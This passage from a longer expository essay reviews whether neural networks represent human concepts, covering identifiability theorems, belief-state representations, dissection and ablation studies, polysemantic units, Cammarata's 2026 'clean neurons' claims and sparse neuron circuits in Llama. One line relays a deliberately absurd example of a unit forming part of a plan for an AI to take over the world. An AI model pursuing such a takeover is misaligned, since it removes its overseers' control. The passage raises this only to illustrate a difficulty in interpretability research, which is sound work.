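The requirement that the equations be independent is called the diversity condition, and it plays the same role as the "festival" tag. Language models meet it easily. GPT-2, for example, chooses among about 50,000 tokens, far more than the number of units in its last layer. A classifier with ten labels and 512 units in its last layer does not meet the condition, and neither do networks C and D, which have two hidden units and a single yes-or-no answer. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out differences between the hidden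 layers of C and D.

The proof gives some support to the strong reading. It expresses the last layer entirely in terms of the logarithms of the output probabilities, so under the diversity condition this layer contains only the conditional probabilities, in another format. Any concept that researchers find there is a function of those probabilities. But the proof does not cover the earlier layers.

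In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) drop the diversity condition and allow the networks' last layers to differ in size. Two networks with the same probabilities are then still related by a linear transformation in the part of the activations that affects the scores, but the rest of the activations can take any form.

They use this to ask which regularities found in language models must hold in every model with the same probabilities. In some models, a linear formula applied to the activations for a text alone yields the answer the model would give if the text were followed by a question such as "Is the text written in English?" Marconato and colleagues prove that, under a further condition on which part of the activations the formula uses, either all models with the same probabilities have this property or none do. Another well-known regularity need not hold in all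 of them. The step from "easy" to "easiest" is often parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest" in a model's token weights, but in another model with identical probabilities the two steps may be parallel only in the part that affects the scores.

All of this assumes that different networks assign identical probabilities, which real networks never do. Marconato and colleagues also point out that these models cannot match the distribution of real text exactly, because they give every possible text a probability above zero.

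Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, prove that two networks' probabilities can be arbitrarily close in Kullback–Leibler divergence, the quantity that cross-entropy training reduces, even when no linear transformation relates the networks' last layers. They shuffle which list of weights belongs to which answer in a network, then move the activations so that each input's activations are still closest to the weights for its right answer, but those weights have different neighbours. If the weights are large, both networks give almost all the probability to the same top answer and disagree only about the unlikely ones. In a simulation, making the weights six times as large reduced the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the correlation between the two sets of activations, on a scale from 0 to 1, never rose above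 0.001.

Errors in the probabilities of unlikely answers hardly affect the loss. Suppose one in a million pictures like *x* has the label "spaceship", and the network gives this label a probability of one in a billion. The expected loss rises by only about 0.000006. But the last layer depends on the logarithm of the probability, which is off by 6.9.

Nielsen and colleagues also took a classifier with only two units in its last layer and trained it twice on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The two networks had almost the same loss on new pictures, 1.19 and 1.18. In one network, the activations for trucks lay between those for cars and ships, and in the other they lay between those for cars and horses. The networks' probabilities also differed a good deal, so the example shows that activations can be arranged differently in similarly accurate networks, but not that this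 can happen when the probabilities are nearly equal.

The same paper also shows that two networks must have similar last layers if they are close on a stricter measure, which compares the logarithms of the probabilities, including those of unlikely answers. The CIFAR-10 networks were too far apart for this guarantee to apply, but on an artificial task, wider networks were closer to each other on this measure and had more similar last layers.

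### Hidden concepts behind text

The theorems so far compare networks with each other. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, try to connect a network's activations with concepts directly. They assume that every text comes from a combination *c* of hidden concepts, such as its topic and tone, and that the context *x* and the next token *y* are related only through these concepts. Then

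P(*y*|*x*) = Σ P(*y*|*c*) · P(*c*|*x*), summed over all combinations *c*

This is the same calculation as the one with birds and planes, with concepts in place of the classes. They conclude that a model's last layer is approximately a linear transformation of the list of all the values log P(*c*|*x*), plus a constant. If so, a model trained only to predict the next token would learn to estimate how likely each concept is, given the text so far.

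Liu and colleagues describe their conditions as mild, but there are quite a few:

- The model matches the true next-token probabilities.
- The diversity condition holds.
- The context and the next token together almost completely determine the concepts.
- For the tokens used in the proof, learning that a text contains one of them instead of another barely changes the probabilities of the concepts.
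- Once the context is known, swapping one of these tokens for another does not change any concept's probability by a large factor.

The condition that tokens barely shift the concept probabilities is hard to reconcile with the conclusion. The matrix that links concepts to activations is built from these same shifts, so, other things being equal, the smaller the shifts, the less the concepts contribute to the activations. Thirty yes-or-no concepts also have more than a billion combinations, while the last layer of a language model has a few thousand units, so the transformation must merge a huge number of combinations. The condition for recovering hidden classes therefore fails for the full list of combinations, though individual concepts could still survive the merging.

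The researchers tested a consequence of the theorem on 27 concepts with two values each, using examples that differ only in the concept. For each concept, they measured how the activations change when its value changes and trained a linear classifier to detect the concept. In the Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek models they tested, each classifier lined up with the change for its own concept and much less with the changes for the others. But the classifiers and the measured changes came from the same examples, so some of the agreement was to be expected. The researchers also did not test whether the activations follow the logarithms of the probabilities.

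*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) shows that unlabelled data alone cannot guarantee that a network learns to represent each underlying factor separately. Suppose pictures of a ball vary independently in size, *s*, and brightness, *b*, and each follows a standard bell curve. Then *u* = (*s* + *b*)/√2 and *v* = (*s* − *b*)/√2 are also independent, and each also follows a standard bell curve. Varying *u* and *v* would produce exactly the same pictures, equally often, as varying size and brightness, so no number of pictures could determine which pair is the natural one. A network with one unit for *u* and one for *v* could fit the data perfectly without having a unit for size alone.

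Locatello and colleagues prove that infinitely many such alternatives exist for any set of two or more independent factors. They also trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets, using six methods designed to separate factors. The random seed and the settings mattered more than the method, and they could not identify the good models without labels. A method can still succeed in practice if its built-in preferences happen to match the structure of the data, but those preferences have to come from somewhere other than the data.

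This is compatible with Roeder and colleagues' theorem, which allows representations to differ only by a linear transformation, such as replacing size and brightness with *u* and *v*. Equal predictions can show that the last layer contains the size of the ball, but not that any one unit does.

### Beliefs about hidden states

In a sequence, each later token is another label that can help to tell hidden classes apart. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) uses sequences whose source is known exactly. One simple source repeats three steps, producing a 0, then a 1, then a random bit. An observer who joins partway through can use the tokens seen so far to work out how probable each step is to come next. These probabilities are the observer's belief state.

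| Tokens so far | Next step is "0" | Next step is "1" | Next step is "random" | Probability that the next token is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

The three beliefs differ, but they give the same best prediction for the next token, as with the balloon and the blurred picture. They give different predictions for the token after that. If the next token is 1, the probability that another 1 follows is 1/3 for the observer who had seen nothing, 1/2 for the one who had seen 1 then 0, and zero for the one who had seen 0 then 1.

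Shai and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on two other sources, then used linear regression to look for the correct belief states in the networks' activations. For Mess3, a source with three hidden states, the correct beliefs form a fractal when drawn as points, and the same fractal appeared in a two-dimensional slice of the last layer's 64 dimensions. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression no longer recovered them. The fractal is weak evidence that the network represents anything beyond P(Y|X), because for Mess3 one can calculate the beliefs from the next-token probabilities.

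Their other source produces two random bits and then a bit that is 1 if exactly one of the two was 1. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token prediction. The researchers measured how far apart the network's representations of each pair of belief states were. Distances between the correct beliefs explained 95% of the variation in these measurements, while distances between the next-token predictions explained 31%. So the network distinguished belief states even when they gave the same next-token prediction. These distinctions appeared in the layers taken together but not in the last layer, which needs only the next-token probabilities.

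The belief state is a list of conditional probabilities, but they are probabilities of the hidden state, which is neither an input nor an output of the network. A defender of the strong reading can correctly reply that knowing the belief state is equivalent to knowing the probabilities of all possible continuations, so the network still represents only P(Y|X), with the whole future as Y. But this reply weakens the strong reading considerably, because it allows a network that represents "only conditional probabilities" to also keep track of which hidden state the world is in.

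*Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) reports that recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one token at a time, also develop belief states. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) works out what the beliefs should look like for an agent whose own actions affect what it observes next.

Balcells and colleagues extended the experiment to six public language models with up to 9 billion parameters, none of them trained on such sources. They prompted each model with 20,000 letters from one of 40 sources, 30 of which they had designed, so the model had to work out the source from the prompt. Linear regression recovered the belief states with a peak accuracy (R²) between 0.83 and 0.99. For two of the four families of sources, the activations contained information about the beliefs that could not be calculated from the next-token probabilities.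 When the researchers replaced the belief in the activations with a different one, the model's predictions shifted to match the new belief, but inserting a random belief did not have this effect.

The intervention is less conclusive than it looks. A belief determines the next-token probabilities, so changing the belief also changes them, and the model may have responded only to the changed probabilities. Balcells and colleagues say it remains unresolved whether the additional information affects predictions beyond the next token.

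*Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) gives new evidence about the built-in preferences that Locatello and colleagues asked for. Its training sequences come from five hidden processes that run in parallel, each with a three-dimensional state. The network receives one arbitrary token for each combination of their outputs, so nothing in a token shows that there are five processes. A joint record of the combined states would vary in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while five separate records need only 2 each, or 10 in total. The networks settled on about 10, even when they had room for all 242. When the researchers made the processes depend on each other, so that separate records lost some accuracy, the networks still began with separate records and only gradually moved away from them.

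Transformers seem biased toward splitting their world into parts, even though the loss alone does not require it. Each part occupies its own small group of dimensions rather than a single unit. The processes studied are artificial.

### Good orbits, bad physics

Training does not push a network to learn a distinction that makes no difference to its predictions. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), researchers trained a transformer on the orbits of planets, and it predicted trajectories accurately even in solar systems that were not in its training data. To test whether it had also learned Newtonian mechanics, they gave it a small amount of data on a new task, predicting the forces on the planets, and looked at how it extrapolated. A model that relied on Newton's laws should extrapolate to the right forces. This one did not, and the formula that best fit its answers was a nonsensical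 law of force. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) investigates why, and reports that the failure persisted with training sets of up to 20 billion tokens.

Kepler predicted planetary positions from ellipses decades before Newton explained the orbits with gravity. Someone who knows the shape and timing of an orbit can work out the planet's next position without any idea of force. The concept of gravity would help with other questions, such as how a spacecraft moves near two planets, but the training data of a network that only predicts orbits doesn't include such questions. A language model's training data can include physics textbooks, where the next word of a worked solution often depends on Newton's law.

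*The World Inside Neural Networks*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a model trained on a simulated car in a valley to predict the next picture from the current state and a random push to the left or right. Nobody labelled the car's position, but the model needed it to predict the next picture. The model's activations for different positions formed a curve, with neighbouring positions next to each other. When the researchers moved the activations along this curve, the car in the predicted picture drove smoothly up and down the hill. These results satisfy both of Freiesleben's conditions for representing a concept, coactivation and functional role.

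### Human features and others

Position is a concept that people also use. Nothing in the argument about hidden classes requires this, since a class can matter to the label without anybody having a word for it. Freiesleben distinguishes four kinds of feature that a network could use to tell sweaters from shoes:

- Definitional features, such as the shape that makes something a sweater.
- Likely cues that people also use, such as pleats or shoelaces.
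- Likely cues that people do not use, such as a texture typical of sweaters.
- Spurious features, which are peculiar to the dataset, such as a certain colour or background.

Freiesleben thinks networks use all four. Transfer learning is one reason to believe that they do not rely only on spurious features. Engineers commonly take a network trained for one task and adapt it to another with little new data, and this works well. If the network had learned only the quirks of its original dataset, it would be no better a starting point for the new task than random weights. But transfer learning could work whether the network had learned cues that people use or reliable cues that they do not. For evidence of human concepts in particular, he cites concept activation vectors, a method that compares a layer's activity with examples of a concept.

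Adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly in a way that makes a network go wrong, count against the idea that networks use only human concepts. In one case, noise too faint to see made an image classifier label a panda as a gibbon. In another, a small printed patch made a classifier label the objects next to it as toasters.

According to Freiesleben, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) proposed that well-trained networks make such mistakes because they pick up patterns that people do not use but that predict the label on new pictures as well as old ones. For some years before that, it had seemed natural to take the mistakes as a sign that networks had learned mostly faulty concepts.

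A pattern can be reliable even if people can't see it. Suppose that brightness runs from 0 to 1 and that pictures of sweaters are on average brighter than pictures of shoes by 0.01 in each of 10,000 pixels. Each pixel also varies randomly from picture to picture, with a standard deviation of 0.2, so the difference in any one pixel is too small to tell the pictures apart. Added up over all the pixels, though, the difference is 100, and if the pixels vary independently, the standard deviation of the sum is only 20. A network that adds up the pixels would therefore be right more than 99% of the time. Brightening every pixel of a shoe picture by 0.01 would usually make this network classify it as a sweater, and no person would notice the change.

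A network like this has learned something true about the data, but Freiesleben thinks it gives the wrong features priority. Even if a panda's texture looks very much like a gibbon's to a classifier, the animal's shape should overrule it. Other studies he cites found that image classifiers relied more on complex textures than on shape, and more on local shape than on the overall outline. Spurious features, such as the snow around the wolves, are a further problem that researchers can often fix with more varied data. A cue that is reliable everywhere is harder to remove this way.

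Most of this evidence comes from image classifiers of the 2010s. Language models learn from text instead. People choose their words partly based on their concepts, so the hidden classes that help predict a text will often be human concepts. The pixels in an image do not depend on anyone's concepts in this way, although the labels do.

Recent findings fit this expectation. Goodfire lists several from language models, in which the days of the week and the months of the year lie on loops and the years of history lie along a smooth curve. Goodfire explains the loop of months by noting that people write about neighbouring months in similar contexts, so placing January near December and far from June helps a model predict text efficiently. Models trained on images also contain structure that people would recognise, such as surfaces on which colours are arranged by hue, saturation and lightness.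 But researchers chose these examples because they could recognise them, so the examples do not show what share of a network's features match human concepts.

Freiesleben speculates that most of the concepts useful for pure prediction are probably ones that people do not use. Boge worries about what this would mean for science. Researchers have long been concerned about the "Clever Hans" problem, in which a network succeeds on its test data because of cues that are useless elsewhere. The problem is named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language. Boge describes the opposite case, the "Actually Smart Hans Problem", in which a network succeeds because of features that hold up everywhere but for which no human being has a concept. Scientists could then predict things they did not understand, and the network could not provide an explanation.

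Researchers can sometimes close this gap by looking inside the network. Goodfire reports finding a previously unknown class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease, which appeared as a clean curve in the activations of a model trained on epigenomic data (chemical marks that affect how genes work). Under Freiesleben's definition, these biomarkers became a human concept when the researchers described them to other people.

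## Whether single neurons stand for concepts

Even if a network has to distinguish birds from planes to predict well, that distinction could be encoded anywhere inside it. Researchers have mostly looked for concepts in single units, because each unit outputs one number that they can record and change. Freiesleben reviewed the evidence in 2023 and concluded that networks probably do not represent human concepts in single units. Since then, researchers have gathered new evidence from language models, and some who had given up on single units are studying them again.

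### Pictures that maximise a unit's activation

Activation maximisation searches for the input that makes a unit as active as possible. In training, the pictures stay fixed and the algorithm changes the weights. Here the weights stay fixed and the algorithm changes the picture:

1. The researcher picks a unit in a trained image classifier and starts with a picture of random noise.
2. An algorithm calculates, for every pixel, whether making it slightly brighter would raise or lower the unit's activation.
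3. It changes every pixel a little in the direction that raises the activation.
4. It repeats this until the activation stops rising.
5. The researcher looks at the finished picture and describes what it shows.

The result can depend on the starting picture. Suppose *x*₁ measures how much a picture resembles a cat's face and *x*₂ how much it resembles the front of a car, both from 0 to 1, and a unit's activation is the larger of the two. If the starting picture has *x*₁ = 0.6 and *x*₂ = 0.5, only *x*₁ affects the activation, so the algorithm raises *x*₁ to 1 and draws a cat. If the values are swapped, it draws a car.

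Freiesleben has three doubts about the method. First, no single picture is representative of the unit, because the picture varies with the starting noise, the random seed and the exact quantity the algorithm maximises. He reprints three pictures that Olah and colleagues made for one unit with slightly different settings, in which people may see cat heads, car fronts and bee bodies. Second, the pictures look unnatural and ambiguous, so people hoping to find human concepts will probably find some, and may overlook a texture that means nothing to them but predicts the label. His third and most serious doubt is that the procedure doesn't show whether the network uses the unit. A picture of a cat's head doesn't show whether the classifier would get worse at recognising cats without that unit.

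The variation is mainly a problem when researchers draw only one picture. Drawing several can show that a unit responds to more than one thing, as in the example with *x*₁ and *x*₂. Researchers also collect the real inputs that activate a unit most strongly, which avoids unnatural pictures. But these inputs may reveal little about the unit's weaker responses, and they don't show whether the network uses the unit either.

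Researchers can test whether a network uses something by predicting a mistake from visualizations of its units and then trying to cause that mistake. OpenAI's *Introducing Activation Atlases* describes charts that OpenAI and Google researchers built from hundreds of thousands of examples of units acting together. The charts suggested that a classifier distinguishes woks from frying pans partly by the food around them, with noodles counting in favour of a wok. Adding noodles to the corner of a picture then fooled the classifier 45% of the time, and some other attacks designed by people worked up to 93% of the time. So the charts showed something that affects the output. But they show what units represent jointly, whereas earlier work had mostly visualized units one at a time.

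### Overlap with labelled regions

In network dissection, Bau and colleagues scored how well a unit matched a concept instead of judging the match by eye. Each unit in the networks they studied has an activation for each part of a photograph, so they could compare the area where the unit was most active with the region that people had labelled as, say, a wheel. The score, called intersection over union, is the area the two regions share divided by the area that at least one of them covers.

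Suppose the wheels in a set of photographs cover 100 pixels, and a unit's most active area also covers 100.

| Pixels in both regions | Pixels in at least one region | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 192 | 0.04 |
| 46 | 154 | 0.30 |
| 67 | 133 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.00 |

Freiesleben finds the idea impressive but the numbers poor. By his account, Bau and colleagues count a unit as matching a concept if it scores at least 0.04, without explaining this threshold, and their best examples reach only 0.30. In ResNet, which they rate the most interpretable network, only a small fraction of units pass the threshold, and only about a quarter of the labelled concepts match any unit. Most of the matched concepts match many units, up to 37 for "airplane".

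The threshold is as weak as he suggests, since a unit in the example passes even if 92 of its 100 active pixels lie outside every wheel. The threshold is still well above chance, because two regions that each cover a random 1% of all pixels would score about 0.005. A score of 0.04 therefore shows that a unit and a concept overlap somewhat more than they would by chance, but not that the unit is a wheel detector.

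A score of 0.30 is harder to judge. The unit may share 46 of its 100 pixels with the wheels, so that more than half of its activity is elsewhere. Or it may be active only for the hub of every wheel, covering 30 of the 100 wheel pixels. The second unit would be an excellent wheel detector, although it would mark the wheels' outlines badly.

Freiesleben also reports a result in favour of single units. Bau and colleagues rotated a layer's activations, which replaces each unit with a mixture of several, and found that the mixtures matched human concepts less well than the original units did. If concepts had no special connection with units, the mixtures should have matched just as well.

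### Removing units

Overlap measures coactivation, so a unit could have a perfect score and no effect on the predictions. In a 2018 follow-up study led by Zhou, Bau's group tested this by removing units and measuring the effect on performance. According to Freiesleben, overall performance hardly changed, but performance on particular classes fell by about 8% on average, and by 50% in one extreme case. He concludes that removing all 37 airplane units would probably make the network only slightly worse at detecting airplanes. He also cites Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), who found that a network can lose seemingly meaningful units with little or no effect on its performance.

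Damage to particular classes is a better measure of a concept's effect than overall performance. In a network with 1,000 equally common classes, removing a unit that made one class unrecognisable would lower overall accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. The average damage to particular classes, 8%, is modest.

The effect of removing all 37 units cannot be inferred from removing them one at a time, however, because the effects need not add up, as the network with two copies of *h* showed. If the 37 units partly duplicate each other, removing them together could do far more damage than the single removals suggest. It could also do very little if the network recognises airplanes by other means, so one has to remove all 37 together to find out.

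Other research examines how selective units are for particular classes. A unit's selectivity can be measured as the difference between its average activation for its strongest class and its average for all other classes, divided by the sum of the two. The result is 1 for a unit that is active for only one class and 0 for a unit that treats all classes alike. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) added a term to the loss that could encourage or discourage selectivity. According to Freiesleben, discouraging selectivity could improve the networks' performance, while enforcing it made them worse. In a second study, the less selective networks coped better with natural changes to the pictures, while the more selective ones could be more robust against some deliberate attacks.

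These experiments show that a network does not need units for single classes to predict well, which fits the weak reading. They are weaker evidence about units for concepts, because many concepts are shared by several classes. Suppose half of 100 classes are furry animals, and a unit has an activation of 1 for fur and 0 otherwise. Its average activation is 1 for its strongest class and about 0.49 across the other 99, so its selectivity is only 0.34, even though it detects fur perfectly.

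The most favourable older result comes from GAN dissection, in which David Bau and colleagues switched off the tree units of an image-generating network. Freiesleben calls it a strong step in the right direction because it tests what the units do. But the researchers switched off a group of units, so the experiment shows that some units contribute to drawing trees, not that any one of them stands for a tree. Freiesleben ends his chapter with a challenge to show him a network in which individual units coactivate with human concepts and removing those units destroys the concepts' role in the predictions.

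### The unit for cats and cars

The cat-face unit in InceptionV1 that *Zoom In* described also responded to car fronts and cat legs, and it became the standard example of a polysemantic unit. Researchers found many more, such as a unit in an image classifier, mentioned in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026), that was highly active for lipstick and for wild boars. The usual explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that unrelated features share units because networks have more features than units. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) notes that polysemantic units were an obstacle to explaining that network unit by unit.

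Single units seemed to stand for concepts less often in language models. In 2023, researchers at OpenAI had explanations written for the units of GPT-2 XL, an early language model, and checked how well each explanation predicted the unit's activation on new text. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the explanations correlated well with the real activations (0.8 or more) for over 1,000 units but failed for the vast majority. If an explanation only has to account for more than half of the variation, the count is 5,203 out of about 307,000 units, or 1.7%, according to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*. Many researchers stopped treating units as the basic parts of a network. *Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026) still describes the view that they are not the basic parts as the consensus, and *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November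 2026, states that single units often respond strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to people.

On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata published the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata had helped write *Zoom In* and had started the 2023 project at OpenAI, and now works at Goodfire. The essay proposes that the pictures that activate the cat-and-car unit all show a V shape, the outline of both a cat's pointed face and the front of a car seen at an angle. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train also activate the unit, and that round shapes inhibit it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the unit does not respond to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

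"V shape" is a better description than "cats and cars" because it covers things that the old description gave no reason to expect and rules out others. It may be incomplete, since cat legs, which were on the original list, are not obviously V-shaped. On 30 October, Cammarata revised the essay to make clear that the unit still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is what they have in common. To distinguish the two descriptions, one could compare the unit's activation for a plain V on an empty background with its activation for a cat's face, which is the same kind of test as showing the snow detector a wolf on grass. If the plain V activates it much less, the unit detects V-shaped cats and cars, and "V shape" is only part of what it responds to.

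Cammarata thinks the example is typical. The essay, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *I Can See Everything*, attributes most of the remaining cases to "recursive generalization", in which a unit starts with one meaning and gains related ones. One unit in a language model detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Another responded to "pr", to encoded web addresses and to some Bengali text. These seemed unrelated, but the decoded addresses contained words with "pr", and Cammarata found a similar link when translating the Bengali.

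Under superposition, two things share a unit because they are unrelated and rarely occur together, whereas under recursive generalisation they share it because they are similar in some way that matters to the network's predictions. The two cases can look alike to a researcher who sees only a list of examples. For instance, a list containing "iy" and "do it yourself" but not "diy" would look like an arbitrary mixture.

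*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes another possibility. A unit can mix features even in a layer that has room for all of them, because the features lie along combinations of units. For example, a unit may combine the size and brightness of a ball even if there are two units for the two features. So ruling out superposition for a unit doesn't show that its meanings are related.

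### How many units have one job

In many recent language models, a neuron's activation can be strongly negative as well as positive, and Cammarata counts each side of this range, called a pole, separately. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters.

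According to Hindustan Times, Cammarata now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 units in GPT-2 XL have one main meaning. The 2023 project's figure for the same model was 1.7%. A sample of 500 has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, so sampling error cannot explain the difference.

| Model | What a unit had to do to count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | An explanation accounts for over half of the variation in its activation | 1.7% |
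| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | It has one main meaning | about 70% |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | A pole has one main job | about 90% |

Better tools probably explain part of the increase, since today's language models write much better explanations than those of 2023. But the tests also differ. The label "V shape" could correctly describe a unit's main function and still predict its activation poorly, for example if the unit is three times as active for cats as for pool tables. The label would then pass the 2026 test but might fail the 2023 one. Mowshowitz likewise warns that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable.

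Counting poles instead of whole units also raises the share that have a single meaning. A unit that is positive for French text and negative for questions has two unrelated meanings, but each of its poles has only one. If 90% of poles had one meaning and the two poles of a unit were independent, about 81% of units would have one meaning on each side.

The answer has depended on the test. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, a summary of an earlier Anthropic paper, reports that people could quickly form a clear hypothesis about 35% of the neurons in an ordinary language model. Changing the function that turns a neuron's input into its activation raised this to 60%, but may have hidden other features more deeply.

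Examining what activates a unit, and why, can make the count of its jobs less dependent on judgement. *DUNE* (2026) collects texts that activate a unit, groups them by which of the unit's inputs contributed, and splits its incoming weights into one part for each group, so that the parts add up to the original unit. One of its example units needed no splitting because a single group covered it. With such a method, "iy" and "do it yourself" would count as one job if the same inputs drive both and as two if not, regardless of whether a person can think of a phrase that covers them.

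According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay sets too low a bar for saying that a unit has a single meaning, and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. He found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". Cammarata partly anticipates the complaint by proposing that researchers treat a unit's two or three meanings as a group, because the meanings are similar from the network's point of view. The disagreement is therefore partly verbal, since Nanda and Cammarata could agree about everything that activates the "do it yourself" unit and still disagree about whether it is polysemantic.

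The disagreement is partly about facts, because superposition predicts units with unrelated meanings, and the audit found few of them. Researchers at Anthropic, whose work on superposition had done much to spread the hypothesis, similarly found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) that a unit rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. A unit could still have several unrelated uses, as long as they come up in different texts. Other researchers can now check many more units themselves, because Neuronpedia has added 8.6 million units from nine models to its public website, as its *The Residual Stream* (2026) announced on 9 November.

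### Units that a language model uses

Examining what activates a unit cannot show what the unit does. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* provides better evidence. In it, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked how many units it takes to explain a piece of a model's behaviour, and whether it takes fewer learned features. Researchers get these features by training a second network to re-express the activations.

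Their main task is subject-verb agreement. The model, Llama 3.1 8B, reads the beginning of a sentence, such as "The parents", and has to rank "are" above "is". The sentences follow four patterns, some with a distracting noun, as in "The secretaries near the cars". For each pattern, the researchers used 300 pairs of sentences that differ in whether the subject is singular or plural. They scored every unit by its estimated influence on the choice of verb, kept the most influential units as the "circuit", and tested the circuit on 40 new pairs.

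They used two measures, both based on how much higher the model scores the right verb than the wrong one:

- **Faithfulness.** The researchers set every unit outside the circuit to its average activation. If the circuit does the work, the model should still prefer the right verb as strongly as before, which gives a value of 1.
- **Completeness.** They set the units in the circuit to their averages and leave the rest alone. If the circuit contains everything that matters, the preference should disappear, which gives a value of 0.

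Suppose the whole model scores the right verb 4.0 points above the wrong one, and this gap falls to 0.2 when every unit is set to its average. If the gap is 3.8 with the circuit alone, the circuit's faithfulness is (3.8 − 0.2)/(4.0 − 0.2), or about 0.95. If the gap is 0.4 with the circuit removed, its completeness is (0.4 − 0.2)/(4.0 − 0.2), or about 0.05.

Arora and colleagues reached nearly perfect values on both measures with about 200 units, out of more than 450,000 in the model. Learned features did no better for circuits of the same size. Earlier comparisons had treated the outputs of a transformer layer as its neurons. The layer applies a fixed function to each unit separately and then mixes the results into a shorter list of outputs. There is no reason for any one number in that list to have its own meaning, because later layers could work equally well with a rotated version of the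 list. Arora and colleagues used the units before the mixing instead, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. They closed the remaining gap with learned features by using a better method for estimating each unit's influence.

So single units are useful for describing how a language model works, at least on this task. But 200 units is a lot for a choice between singular and plural, even though the model also has to find the subject and ignore other nouns. The result does not suggest that one unit stands for "plural".

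A second experiment comes closer to concepts that people would name. The researchers gave the chat version of the same model 50 two-step questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", which requires going from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. They found 257 influential units for the Dallas question. By hand, they picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions, which other researchers had generated automatically, and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

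To test the groups, they multiplied the activations of each group by a factor between −4 and 4. This changed the model's answer for every group except "state", and the changes fit the groups' labels. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states. The labels fit single units less well. One of the two units in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group responds to words ending in "un". The explanation also leaves out the 234 other influential units.

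One unit does have a clear effect by itself. Its automatic description is the word "is" in sentences about state capitals. The researchers scaled its activation to between 0 and 2 times the normal value on all 50 questions, and in most of them this changed the model's top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas". These changes in activation are moderate compared with the tenfold increase that made Claude 3 Sonnet describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Of all the evidence on single units, this comes closest to meeting Freiesleben's challenge, because the unit is active in the right context and changing its activation usually changes what the model does with the concept.

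An effect on the output is not enough to show that a unit stands for a concept, though. The *Neuron Persona Library* pushed each of 442,368 units in a language model up and then down, one at a time, and asked the model "Who are you?" In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or about 4%, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. It is hard to believe that tens of thousands of units each stand for the model's identity. Pushing a unit can disturb a computation that the unit normally has little to do with, so an intervention has to produce the specific change expected from the proposed concept and leave other abilities intact.

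### What a clean unit proves

Even if Cammarata is right that nearly every unit in a large language model has one main job that a person can describe, some concepts might still have no unit of their own. Network B has no polysemantic units, yet neither of its two units stands for a cat's face.

The same is true of the V-shape unit. V shapes are a human concept, so if the description holds up, a single unit in InceptionV1 tracks a human concept, and the most famous evidence against such units is much weaker. But that concept is not *cat*, because a cat seen from behind has no V-shaped face, and some V-shaped things, such as the corner of a pool table, are not cats. InceptionV1 has to combine this unit with others to recognize cats.

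Clean units also don't show that networks share the concepts people already had. Cammarata describes a unit that tracks the sense of righteousness people feel when a bargain works better than the expensive alternative, and says that units for feelings and social cues like this are among the most common. Most people will recognise the feeling, but few would have listed it among their concepts. It still counts as a human concept under Freiesleben's broad definition, as will almost anything a unit tracks that researchers can describe. Such a broad definition makes it much easier to show that units represent human concepts, but it also makes the result less informative about whether networks had to develop ours.

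An audit also shows only that a unit is active in the right cases. Freiesleben calls this coactivation, and testing the functional condition requires an experiment. A researcher could switch off the V-shape unit and see whether the network gets worse at recognising things with pointed outlines but not at recognising round things. If nothing changes, the unit could be unused, like the whisker unit added to network A, or another unit could be serving the same function. For this reason, the experiments on state capitals are more informative than the percentages from Qwen3-32B, although they cover far fewer units.

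Even a complete list of what each unit does would leave out what units do together. In an example Hindustan Times attributes to Nanda, a unit for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when a unit for socks is active at the same time. The example is meant to be absurd, but the number of combinations is a real difficulty. GPT-2 XL has about 307,000 units, which form some 47 billion pairs, and Cammarata's labels describe each unit separately.

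## Concepts stored across the whole network

Cammarata's labels describe one unit at a time, so they leave out concepts that several units carry together. Freiesleben's third option is that networks learn human concepts but store them holistically, and "holistically" can mean at least four things:

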